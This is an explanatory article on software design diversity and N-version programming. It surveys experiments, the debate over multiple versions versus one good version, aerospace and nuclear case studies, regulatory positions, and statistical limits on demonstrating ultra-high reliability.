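Most of the NASA shortfall comes from the two worst versions, one from Illinois and one from UCLA. They failed together on more than 20,000 inputs, compared with about 2,400 if their failures had been independent. Both programs left the best estimate of acceleration uninitialised after reporting a system failure, but the failures this mistake caused in one program never coincided with those it caused in the other. Nearly all the joint failures came from this mistake in the Illinois program and a different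 mistake, a wrongly initialised variable, in the UCLA program. The 18 trios that contain both programs, out of 1,140, account for more than 80 per cent of all the wrong majorities.

Other coincident failures came from a shared misconception. To find a broken sensor, the programs make six comparisons, one for each pair of the four faces. Five versions, from three of the universities, mishandled the case in which four of the six comparisons were out of tolerance, generally because their programmers assumed it would never arise. Walker and Caglayan conclude that spreading the teams over several sites was not enough to prevent such errors. They list 14 pairs of versions whose failures were correlated because of related misconceptions, and 17 in which unrelated errors caused coincident failures.

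### Programs from an online judge

A few dozen versions of one program can't show whether a gain of 13 or 19 is typical. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) used a much larger collection to study how programs fail together. The programs came from the Online Judge, a programming competition website that publishes problems, accepts solutions from anyone and usually replies only "Correct" or "Wrong Answer". Its archive then held more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems. For most of the problems analysed, van der Meulen ran each program on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs and automatically compared its outputs with those of a correct program.

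The study measured pairs of programs rather than trios and counted only failures that a pair would not detect, so its gains are not directly comparable with those from majority voting. If failures were independent, the gain from pairing would be a factor of 10 for programs that fail on one in 10 inputs and a factor of 10,000 for programs that fail on one in 10,000.

Unreliable programs failed almost independently of each other. For reliable ones, van der Meulen found that adding a second version made undetected failure about a hundred times rarer on average. Reliable programs therefore gain more from a second version, but far less than independence predicts. In the beta-factor model, a hundredfold gain corresponds to about one failure in a hundred being shared. A plausible reason that reliable programs are further from independence is that poor programs fail in many different ways, whereas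 the failures left in good ones cluster on the few inputs that are hard for everybody.

Pairing programs written in different languages added only a little benefit. The languages were C, C++ and Pascal, which have much in common, so this is a weak test of forced diversity. Van der Meulen also tried run-time checks, in which a program tests whether its own results are plausible. They helped much less than a second version and far less consistently, because whether a check caught the programmers' mistakes depended largely on luck.

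The collection is large, so these averages are much more reliable than those from a single experiment. But the programs are small, the programmers chose to take part, and nobody controlled how they worked. Someone who knows only that an answer was wrong also debugs differently from an engineer who can examine a failing test.

### Hatton's argument for several ordinary versions

A large gain does not by itself justify the cost of extra versions, because the same money could improve a single program. Hatton (1997), *N-version design versus one good version*, compares the two options. Hatton accepts that versions do not fail independently, but argues that voting among three programs of ordinary quality still cuts failures by a large factor. On his reading of the evidence, a single program built with the best available methods is better than an ordinary one by a smaller factor. He concludes that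 three ordinary versions are the better purchase, especially where failure is expensive.

With Knight and Leveson's versions, voting among three programs cut the failure rate by a factor of 19. At that gain, a single program that cost as much as three ordinary ones would be more reliable than the trio only if it failed less than a nineteenth as often as one ordinary program.

Hatton went further and claimed that the advantage of several versions grows as the required reliability rises. This also assumes that the gain from voting increases as the versions improve, even if more slowly than it would if failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini of City University in London questioned that assumption.

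They first imitated better and worse development processes by removing versions from Knight and Leveson's set. Here are some of their results, as failures per million inputs:

| Versions kept | One version | Vote of three | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 7 | 2,406 | 299 | 8 |
| All 27 | 698 | 37 | 19 |
| Best 23 | 191 | 26 | 7 |
| Best 18 | 70 | 1.5 | 47 |
| Best 12 | 17 | 0.18 | 92 |

The gain fluctuates, but it tends to be larger for better versions, as Hatton supposed. However, the highest gains are based on very few coincident failures, only about four for the gain of 92.

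The NASA data show a different pattern. The experimenters had sorted their inputs by how many sensors had already failed and whether another failed during the run, and some of these conditions were much harder for the programs than others. In failures per million inputs, the results were:

| Sensors already failed | Another fails during the run | One version | Vote of three | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
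| 1 | No | 38 | 18 | 2.1 |
| 0 | No | 73 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 2 | No | 83 | 17 | 4.9 |
| 0 | Yes | 472 | 140 | 3.4 |
| 1 | Yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 |
| 2 | Yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 |

Voting helped least where the versions were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment studied how reliability affects dependence. Knight and Leveson's set improves only because someone discards bad programs after seeing them fail, and the NASA table compares the same programs under different conditions. Neither comparison tests the effect of giving programmers better methods. But if the trend can go in either direction, Hatton's extrapolation is unsafe.

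The Eckhardt-Lee model shows why both trends are possible. In the task where 1 per cent of inputs are hard and each makes a tenth of programs fail, voting makes failure 3.6 times rarer. A better process could make programs ten times more reliable in two ways. If it makes each program ten times less likely to fail on each hard input, voting makes failure 34 times rarer. If it makes nine tenths of the hard inputs safe and leaves the rest as hard as before, the gain from voting stays at 3.6.

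Better testing can also reduce the gain from voting. If the original task is extended with a further 0.025 per cent of inputs on which 40 per cent of programs fail, the gain is 3.0. If testing then removes every failure except those on the added inputs, single versions become 11 times more reliable but the gain drops to 1.1. To predict whether the gain will rise or fall, a manager would have to know which failures a better process prevents, and Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone can know this in advance.

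### The case for one good version

Pike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, concedes that voting improves reliability but considers the improvement too small for its cost, compared with other kinds of fault tolerance. Pike cites a 2001 analysis by Lui Sha of whether a project with a fixed budget should pay for one thorough implementation or three less thorough ones. Sha almost always favored the single implementation.

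That conclusion depends on how much less reliable the less-funded versions are. If each fails three times as often as the well-funded program would, a 13-fold gain from voting still makes the trio about four times more reliable than that program. If each fails 20 times as often, the trio is less reliable.

Extra testing seems to improve software only slightly once it is already well tested. Littlewood and colleagues describe this as a law of diminishing returns in debugging. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one study of large IBM systems, a third of the faults found would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. This supports Hatton's position, because a third year of testing one program may achieve less than a second program would.

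When software still contains elementary mistakes, verification can reduce failures more than voting does. Removing the two worst of the 20 NASA versions would have lowered the average failure rate to about 0.00014, a 37-fold reduction, whereas voting achieved a 13-fold reduction. The main faults in those two versions were failures to initialise something, which reviewers and tools routinely check for. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports a similar pattern from the system testing of 20 functionally equivalent programs. Testers found 61 faults, seven of which appeared in similar form in several programs. Most of those seven were trivial and easy to detect by proper testing, although one occurred in as many as 14 programs. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

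Keeping teams apart can also weaken other defences. Boeing chose a single version of the flight control software for its 777 because separate versions would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch errors in the requirements.

A project with several versions can also use recovery blocks instead of voting, running one version at a time and testing its output. Walker and Caglayan compared the two methods. With three versions of the NASA program, recovery blocks would be more reliable than voting if the acceptance test caught at least 80.5 per cent of wrong outputs. With a test that caught 95 per cent, they would remain more reliable up to about five versions. The calculation assumes that the test never rejects a correct output and misses errors independently of the versions' failures. Van der Meulen's erratic results with run-time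 checks suggest that such a test may be hard to write.

### Choosing between them

Averages can hide the main attraction of using several versions, which Littlewood and colleagues compare to insurance. Software projects vary widely in quality, so a manager who commissions only one program may get an unusually bad one, and using several versions reduces that risk. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, eight of the 27 versions had at most six failures in total, so each was more reliable alone than the average trio. But a manager could not have used the acceptance tests to pick out these eight, because all 27 versions had passed.

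In the NASA experiment, two of the programs each failed on around 5 per cent of inputs. A project that commissioned one program would have had a one in ten chance of getting one of these two, and a project that commissioned three would have had a 1.6 per cent chance of getting both. The other 98.4 per cent of trios failed on average on fewer than 70 inputs in a million. That average includes trios with one bad program, whose failures the voter had to mask.

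The cost of extra versions depends on the project. Coding costs rise in proportion to the number of versions, but one specification serves them all, and comparing versions with each other can make testing cheaper. Shape of Code puts the cost of N versions at around N times that of one, although language models have now made additional programs much cheaper. Whether extra versions are worth buying also depends on how reliable the first one is. A manager with a poor program should probably repair it before buying others, but has fewer alternatives once testers stop finding faults in it.

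The value of a second version also depends on whether the system can stop safely when its versions disagree. An average pair of NASA programs failed together on about 0.014 per cent of inputs, so a pair that stops at every disagreement would fail dangerously about 38 times less often than one version. That improvement is nearly three times as large as the one from voting among three versions, and it takes two thirds of the programming. But the average pair would also stop on about one input in a hundred because only one of its programs had failed. A system that must keep running needs a third version to settle such disagreements, and it would fail dangerously more often than a pair that stops.

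## Different designs in aircraft, railways and reactors

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, after the same fault disabled both its main and backup guidance units. Each unit, called an inertial reference system, calculated the rocket's orientation and speed from its own sensors. The backup ran in parallel with the main unit, ready to take over. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software, and the software was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

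Part of the program aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that a countdown could restart quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but its engineers kept it, apparently because they were reluctant to change software that worked. In flight, the alignment routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. The backup had already shut down for the same reason.

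Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an error of this kind. To limit the load on the processor, they protected only four, judging that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were wrong about horizontal speed. There is no evidence that anyone checked this judgment against the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the specification.

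The Board traced the shutdown rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Stopping a computer and switching to an identical one makes sense after a random failure, but here the rule shut down two computers whose hardware was working. A separately written program might have converted the number safely, but its programmers would have worked from a specification that had the same shutdown rule and omitted the same trajectory. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists simpler remedies, including switching off the alignment function after lift-off, testing the complete system with realistic data, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data.

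### Stopping safely or carrying on

A system can respond to an error by stopping only if it has a safe state to stop in, as a train does when it waits at a red signal. Such a system can compare the outputs of two versions and stop whenever they disagree. This fail-stop comparison needs no third version because the system does not have to work out which one is wrong. A rocket or an aircraft in flight has no safe state to stop in, so it has to mask the wrong output.

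A voting trio lets more wrong outputs through than a fail-stop pair, as the NASA figures showed, because any two of its versions can outvote the third. A wrong majority can be up to three times as likely as a joint failure of one pair. Bishop makes a similar calculation for faults. If each version independently has a 10 per cent chance of containing a fault, there is a 1 per cent chance that both versions in a pair are faulty and a 2.8 per cent chance that at least two of a trio are. Counting all these cases as unsafe is pessimistic, because two faulty versions may fail on different inputs.

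Ericsson's railway interlocking, which prevents signals from giving two trains conflicting routes, entered service in Gothenburg, Sweden, in 1978. It runs two separately written programs on one computer and carries out a command only if both programs issue it. Bishop considers N-version programming a reasonable choice for interlocking because the requirements are well established and engineers cannot realistically use a different function for the second channel.

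### Flight controls

Airbus flight controls must keep working, but they are built from computers that stop when they detect an error. The A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital electrical flight controls. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes its design. Each flight control computer has a control channel and a monitoring channel. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. The aircraft has four of these computers, and any one of them can control it. Three would meet the safety requirements, and the fourth allows the aircraft to take off with one out of order.

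The computers are of two types, with different manufacturers and processors. Each type has one program for control and another for monitoring, so there are four programs. A fault in one program could stop every computer of that type, but the other type would still be running. Airbus developed all four programs to the strictest civil aviation standard of the time and treated their differences as an additional precaution. Avižienis, by contrast, had once suggested using several versions to save on verification.

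By December 1992 the A320 had flown 1.5 million hours. In one incident, both computers of one type stopped working after the air conditioning failed, because a batch of them contained a component that could not tolerate the full temperature range. The computers of the other type took over. Their different hardware protected the aircraft from a common-mode fault, but the fault was in hardware, not software.

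The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has three identical primary flight computers. Each contains three processors of different makes (Intel, Motorola and AMD), and each processor needs its own compiler. The system uses the middle value of the computers' outputs.

Boeing originally planned to have separate programs as well. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reports that Boeing assigned three teams at the supplier, GEC-Avionics, to write them. According to a source close to the supplier, the teams asked for so many clarifications of the specification that development slowed, and Boeing finally had one team write a single program for all three computers. Ashmore and colleagues cite an article by Yeh on an earlier Boeing project, the 7J7, where the teams' questions had irreparably compromised their independence. Boeing also chose a single program partly to keep software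 and system engineers in close contact.

Ashmore and colleagues nevertheless write that different teams developed the software for the 777's three processors. The newspaper's account fits better with their observation that most of the dissimilarity comes from the processors and compilers. The number of questions also depends on the specification. Bishop reports an average of 150 questions per team in the NASA experiment, but 11 in a later experiment with a better-managed process.

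The Space Shuttle had the reverse arrangement, with identical computers and different software. Four computers ran the primary flight program, written by IBM, and a fifth ran a smaller backup program from Rockwell. The crew could switch to the backup only by hand, and never needed to do so in flight. The second program also introduced a new way to fail when a timing mismatch between the primary and backup software delayed the Shuttle's first launch by two days in April 1981.

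These designs protect against different faults. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, a joint report by the aviation authorities of the European Union, the United States, Canada and Brazil, notes that different compilers give no protection against mistakes in the source code or the requirements. Different source code gives none against mistakes in the requirements. The same reasoning extends to processors and functions:

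| What differs | Mistakes it can protect against | Mistakes that can still affect every channel |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Design of one processor | Source code, requirements |
| Compiler | One compiler | Source code, requirements |
| Source code | Coding of one program | Requirements |
| Function | Requirements for one function | Shared sensor data, wrong assumptions about the whole plant or aircraft |

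### Measuring a different quantity

Functional diversity means giving two channels different tasks that serve the same purpose. Suppose two teams write programs to shut down a reactor when the coolant gets too hot. Both programs read temperatures, so however well the teams are separated, both programs are likely to have trouble with the same difficult cases, such as a reading near the end of the sensor's range. If the second program uses pressure instead, an accident that causes such a temperature reading may produce an ordinary pressure reading. A wrong temperature limit in the requirements would not affect the second program either.

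The advantage comes from a lower covariance between the channels' difficulty functions, but it has limits. If an accident raises the temperature but hardly changes the pressure, the temperature program has no backup. Other conditions, such as start-up, may be hard for both programs.

Using different sensors with the same program has a smaller effect. Ashmore and colleagues call this data diversity. It can help if a sensor breaks or if only one particular value triggers a fault, because the copies receive slightly different numbers. But working sensors on one aircraft all measure much the same situation, so if the program mishandles flight over the North Pole, every copy will mishandle it.

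Reactor designers can go further and separate the whole chain from sensor to shutdown mechanism. Bishop describes the Canadian CANDU reactor, in which two diverse computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms. Either system can stop the reactor, so there is no voter and the outputs need not match.

The Sizewell B reactor in England has a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary one that uses magnetic logic circuits and no software, so a programming mistake cannot disable both. The primary system was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Littlewood and colleagues report that a later study found the plant's risk would still be tolerable at one in 1,000, and the British nuclear inspectorate accepted that figure.

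Aircraft designers have fewer choices, because every channel has to move the same control surfaces. The Certification Management Team recommends an alternative function that is simpler than the main one and relies on fewer sensors. Writing the same requirement once as text and once as a diagram does not count as a different function. On the 777, pilots can switch off the primary flight computers and send their commands directly to the electronics that move the control surfaces. This simpler mode does not depend on the large program that all three primary computers share.

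### Failures in service

Several failures in service have followed the pattern of Ariane 5. Ashmore and colleagues describe one at NATS, Britain's air traffic control provider. A primary server hit a software fault and shut down, and so did the secondary server, which ran the same software. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. In another case, all the computers on a military aircraft failed and restarted whenever it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft coasted through the restarts without the pilot noticing, and engineers found the fault only because a weapons test required detailed recordings. Dozens of these aircraft were already in service, so a common-mode fault can evidently go undetected for a long time if its effects are brief.

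Different software does not prevent every common-mode failure. On 14 June 2020, a China Airlines Airbus A330 landed in Taipei, and all three of its primary flight control computers shut down at almost the same time at touchdown. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. All 87 people on board were safe, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

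The control and monitoring channels in each computer had not been synchronised closely enough. They read different input values and disagreed, so the computers disconnected themselves, as designed. As in the consistent comparison problem, the channels can disagree even if both programs are correct, so writing the programs separately gives no protection against this failure. Such failures are rare. Aircraft using the software had completed more than 8.7 million flights without another report of the problem.

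Replicas can also fail together because of a fault in the equipment that supplies their data. Johnson and Holloway analysed an incident on 1 August 2005, when a Boeing 777 flying on autopilot from Australia to Malaysia suffered a serious upset. The unit that processes motion and air data had a software fault that let it use an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The primary flight computers and the autopilot then used the unit's incorrect output. Each flight computer contains three different processors, but they cannot correct a wrong measurement that they all receive.

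Daniels and Tudor (2022) write in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the industry standard DO-178B, or its successor DO-178C, failed to implement its requirements correctly. In several accidents the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. For example, an Airbus A320 overran the runway in Warsaw in 1993 after a rule that both main landing gear struts must register weight delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified.

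A second program written from the same requirements would have behaved the same way. Daniels and Tudor conclude that the industry should concentrate on writing better requirements and proving mathematically that programs meet them. Tudor's firm sells a tool for such proofs. The accident record they cite is also weak evidence against using different programs, because the airliners in service include Airbuses that already use them, and nobody knows how those aircraft would have fared with a single program.

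### What regulators accept

Aviation authorities disagreed for years about whether careful development of a single program is enough. Daniels and Tudor report that the European agency, EASA, would not accept such development as the only protection against a common-mode fault that could cause a total loss of flight controls. EASA said it did not insist on dissimilar software, but it did require some independence. It set out this position in a 2014 draft that it never formally issued. The American authority, the FAA, took a different view.

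The Certification Management Team's report describes the common approach that specialists from the two agencies and their Canadian and Brazilian counterparts met to agree on between February 2022 and April 2025. Under this approach, a manufacturer must develop its systems carefully to leave as few mistakes as possible and design them to tolerate the mistakes that remain, and neither measure can replace the other. The manufacturer must search the design for any single mistake that could defeat several supposedly independent channels and cause a catastrophe, add protection where feasible, and justify any remaining exposure. The authorities accept that full protection may be impossible for systems as complex as electrical flight controls.

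Under this approach, a manufacturer can claim credit for a second program but must state which mistakes it does and does not protect against. The report allows no probabilities for development mistakes in this analysis, so the manufacturer cannot multiply the two programs' failure rates to claim a very low joint rate. The guidance in DO-178C is similarly cautious. According to Ashmore and colleagues' summary, the degree of dissimilarity between programs is usually impossible to measure, so different versions normally serve as extra protection on top of the standard's other requirements.

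Nuclear regulators give diversity a larger role but are no more willing to assume independence. A 2011 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, quoted by Ashmore and colleagues, says that some form of diversity may be necessary in addition to good design and quality assurance. The guide also warns that versions written from the same requirements may not fail independently. In a common position revised in 2022, an international group of nuclear regulators calls for an analysis of common software failures across every computer-based barrier. The group acknowledges that the choice of diversity methods rests on engineering judgement, with only limited support from research.

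## How far joint reliability can be shown in advance

Regulators will not let a manufacturer multiply two programs' failure rates, but they set targets that are hard to support in any other way. A failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give one derivation of this figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million flight hours. If each aircraft has ten systems that can each fail catastrophically in ten ways, engineers must keep each of these 100 failures below about one in a billion hours to expect none in the life of the fleet.

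### The Butler-Finelli argument

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that no statistical method can show that software meets such a target, whether the system runs one version or several.

Their first premise is that direct testing takes too long. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait:

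| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure is weak evidence of a failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) worked out a test with a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a good system and about a 1 per cent chance of accepting one that fails ten times as often. The test has to run until the third failure, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

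Extrapolating from the debugging record does not shorten the test enough. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Faster testing helps systems that receive few inputs. If an input arrives once a day and can be tested in a tenth of a second, the whole test is expected to last only 1.3 years. Flight controls, however, process ten or more inputs a second.

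The second premise is that if the versions failed independently, multiplying their failure probabilities would solve the problem. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. Testing one version for about 53 days without a failure would give 99 per cent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than that. If failures were independent, a majority would be wrong about three times in a trillion executions, or roughly once in 100 million hours. Showing this with the same confidence by testing one copy of the whole system would take nearly 50,000 years.

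Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli put the chance of system failure in an hour between zero and about 0.01. They get the upper figure by counting every failure of any version as a system failure. Because a wrong majority requires two versions to fail at once, the upper bound can be lowered to 0.005, which is still 500,000 times the figure under independence.

The third premise is that nobody can establish independence at this level without the test that multiplying the versions' failure probabilities was supposed to replace. A voting trio fails whenever two of its versions fail together, so it fails at least as often as any two of them fail together. To show that the trio meets a one-in-a-billion target, engineers would have to show that joint failures of every pair are at least that rare.

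A long test without coincident failures can be badly misleading. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that independence predicts about three system failures in ten billion hours, but versions actually fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would then have about a 92 per cent chance of showing no coincident failure, even though the failure rate predicted by assuming independence would be more than 300 times too low.

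A model that allows for dependence has the same weakness as one that assumes independence. It needs a formula that links the joint failure rate to something measurable, and experiments could supply one only by using programs that fail often enough to observe. Knight and Leveson's experiment could refute independence for programs that failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs, but no feasible experiment could confirm independence, or any other formula, for programs that almost never fail. Butler and Finelli allow that someone might find a suitable formula by analysis. Otherwise they see two choices, both unwelcome to them, which are to relax the requirements or to give up on demonstrating them by experiment.

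The argument limits what anyone can demonstrate, but does not show that such reliability is unattainable. It has held up well. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back on a similar argument they had made two decades earlier. Cheap computers had since made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt about such tests is whether the simulator and the answers taken as correct can be trusted. The targets had also tightened, from a failure probability of one in ten million demands for the protection system at Sizewell B to one in a billion for the system proposed for a newer British reactor design.

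Littlewood and Strigini hold that the limit on how much reliability can be shown in advance depends on the system and the evidence available for it. They reject the fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands that other writers often attribute to them. They also disagree with people who would certify systems without a demonstration of reliability because none is possible. They consider it a benefit of doing a calculation if it shows that there is little ground for confidence.

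### Bounds without independence

Even if engineers know nothing about how failures coincide, the separate reliabilities still restrict the joint one. The Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds give the exact range. If m components work with probabilities r₁ to rₘ, then

max(0, r₁ + … + rₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all work) ≤ the smallest r,

the largest r ≤ P(at least one works) ≤ min(1, r₁ + … + rₘ).

For four equally reliable components, the bounds are:

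| Reliability of each | All must work: range | All must work: if independent | One is enough: range | One is enough: if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.316 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.996 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9999 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.961 | 0.99 to 1 | 0.99999999 |

Four stages that each work on three quarters of inputs may never all work on the same input, because each could fail on a different quarter. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the guaranteed joint reliability of a chain of m stages is zero whenever their average reliability is 1 − 1/m or less. A chain of ten stages is therefore not guaranteed to work on any input unless its stages' average reliability is more than 0.9.

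A chain of very reliable stages has nearly the same guaranteed reliability whether or not failures are assumed to be independent. For four stages at 0.99 each, the lower bound without that assumption is 0.96, which is almost the same as the independent figure. Without independence, a group of redundant components is guaranteed only to work as often as its best member, and adding more replicas of the same quality does not raise that bound. Any claim that redundancy improves reliability therefore requires some knowledge of how often the replicas fail together.

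### Measuring some of the joint results

Measuring smaller groups of components can narrow the range of possible joint success rates. Suppose A, B and C each succeed on 60 per cent of tasks. From these rates alone, the three might never all succeed on the same task. But suppose tests also show that each pair succeeds together on 46.5 per cent of tasks. The tasks where A and B both succeed and the tasks where A and C both succeed all fall within the 60 per cent where A succeeds. The two sets must therefore overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33 per cent of tasks, and on these all three components succeed. The upper limit is 46.5 per cent, because all three cannot succeed together more often than any pair does.

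Bhardwaj and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general certificate with a linear program, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value of a sum under linear constraints. Four components have 16 possible patterns of success and failure, each with an unknown probability. These probabilities must be non-negative, add up to 1, and match the measured success rates of single components, pairs and larger groups. The program finds the distribution that meets these constraints and has all four components succeeding together least often.

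The measured rates come from a limited sample, so each gets a confidence interval wide enough that, with at least 95 per cent probability, all the intervals contain the true rates. The resulting lower bound on joint reliability holds with the same confidence. The bound requires no assumption about how failures depend on each other, but the tasks must be independent draws from the mix the system will meet in use. If the mix of tasks or the model changes, the bound must be certified again.

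The method's main test used 717 tasks that four AI agents running the same model had all attempted. All four succeeded on 53.3 per cent of them.

| Success rates used | Range if the rates were exact | Floor with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs (10 rates) | 0.508 to 0.557 | 0.2455 |
| Single agents, pairs and trios (14 rates) | 0.527 to 0.534 | 0.4116 |

Adding the four trio rates raised the floor by almost 17 percentage points. Most of the remaining distance to 0.533 comes from sampling error, as the middle column shows, so a larger sample would raise the floor further. Measuring more rates does not always help, because each interval must then be wider. Fixing the widths in advance for all 14 rates removes this problem, and here it lowered the ten-rate floor only to 0.2357.

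Counting the tasks in the same data on which all four agents succeeded would give a lower bound of about 0.50. The certificate is therefore useful mainly when engineers have run overlapping parts of a system on the same tasks but have never run the whole system. Butler and Finelli's argument still applies, because supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours would require measuring joint rates to that precision.

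Engineers often fit a model of the dependence instead. A common choice is the one-factor Gaussian copula, in which each component's success depends partly on a hidden score that all the components share. Under the fitted model, the chance that A, B and C all succeed is 0.392. But the same rates for single components and pairs are also compatible with a true value of 0.330, and engineers cannot distinguish the two cases from those rates alone.

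Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated data that did not follow the fitted model, with a true value of 0.330, and used that model to calculate a lower limit that should be below the true value 95 per cent of the time. It was below the true value in 36 per cent of trials with 250 tasks and in 1 per cent with 2,000, because the safety margin shrinks as data accumulate and the limit approaches 0.392. When the simulated data did follow the model, the limit was below the true value in 94 to 96 per cent of trials. The linear program's lower limit was below the true value in all 1,600 trials, whether or not the data followed the model.

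### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a legitimate way to multiply two probabilities for one kind of two-channel system. They started from the Sizewell B reactor, whose primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is fault-free. The secondary system is simple enough to make that claim plausible. Either channel can shut the reactor down, so a dangerous failure requires both to fail on the same demand.

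Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that at least one possible demand would make it fail dangerously. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × p_B

= p_A × p_B.

The probabilities can be multiplied in the last line because whether B contains a fault was settled before the demand arrived. Knowing that B contains a fault doesn't help predict whether this demand is hard, so A's chance of failing remains p_A. By contrast, if B failed on a particular demand, that demand is probably hard, which makes A more likely to fail on it too.

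The same result follows from the difficulty function. Only imperfect programs can fail, so the share of possible B programs that fail on any input x is at most p_B. Replacing θ_B(x) with the constant p_B overstates how often B fails, but it makes every input equally hard for B, and constant difficulty in one channel is enough for independence. The drawback is that p_B is usually much larger than B's probability of failing on a demand. If a program has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that affects one demand in a million, p_B is 0.01 although the program almost never fails.

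An assessor still has to estimate p_B. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values between 0.01 and 0.0001 are credible for a simple channel with a mechanically checked proof, but admit that nobody has experience making such estimates. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody records how often properties that engineers have "proved" turn out to be false.

Testing may not help much either. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, show that in the worst case even an endless run of successful tests does not raise confidence in perfection, because a program with a tiny failure probability would pass them too. They propose to claim only that B is quasi-perfect, with a failure probability below some small number ε. The bound then becomes

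p_A × p_B + ε(1 − p_B),

where p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. For a reactor that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, an ε of 0.0001 gives a 99 per cent chance of no failure. Yet if p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, that ε makes the bound 11 times larger than p_A × p_B alone. The assessor would need a much smaller ε to keep the benefit of multiplying.

Uncertainty about p_A and p_B also reintroduces dependence. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the task is easy, with p_A = 0.0001 and p_B = 0.01, or hard, with p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.1. Multiplying the averages gives a bound of about 30 failures per million demands, but averaging the two products gives about 50. Littlewood and Rushby argue that only causes common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, should link an assessor's beliefs about them, and that the difficulty of particular demands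 should not. But Zhao and colleagues think that a failure of A may suggest that the whole problem is difficult, and so lower confidence in B.

To allow for common causes, Littlewood and Rushby add a term C, the probability that some shared fault defeats both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B.

With C at 0.00001, p_A at 0.001 and p_B at 0.01, the bound is 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands. If engineers improved both channels until p_A and p_B were 0.0001, the product of the two would fall to one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 0.00001 because of C. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim no figure lower than 0.00001 for common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby accept that readers may take their result as a warning against claims of extreme reliability.

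Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo's method avoids the term C with the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts." An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 0.0001, and 90 per cent confident that p_B is too, can be 85 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. This holds however the two beliefs are related, but the method puts no limit on how unreliable the system might be in the remaining 15 per cent of cases.

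Perfection also depends on choosing the right property to check. In May 1997, an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 stalled repeatedly. An onboard monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft actually rolled that fast, the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so proving that its software met the specification would not have prevented this.

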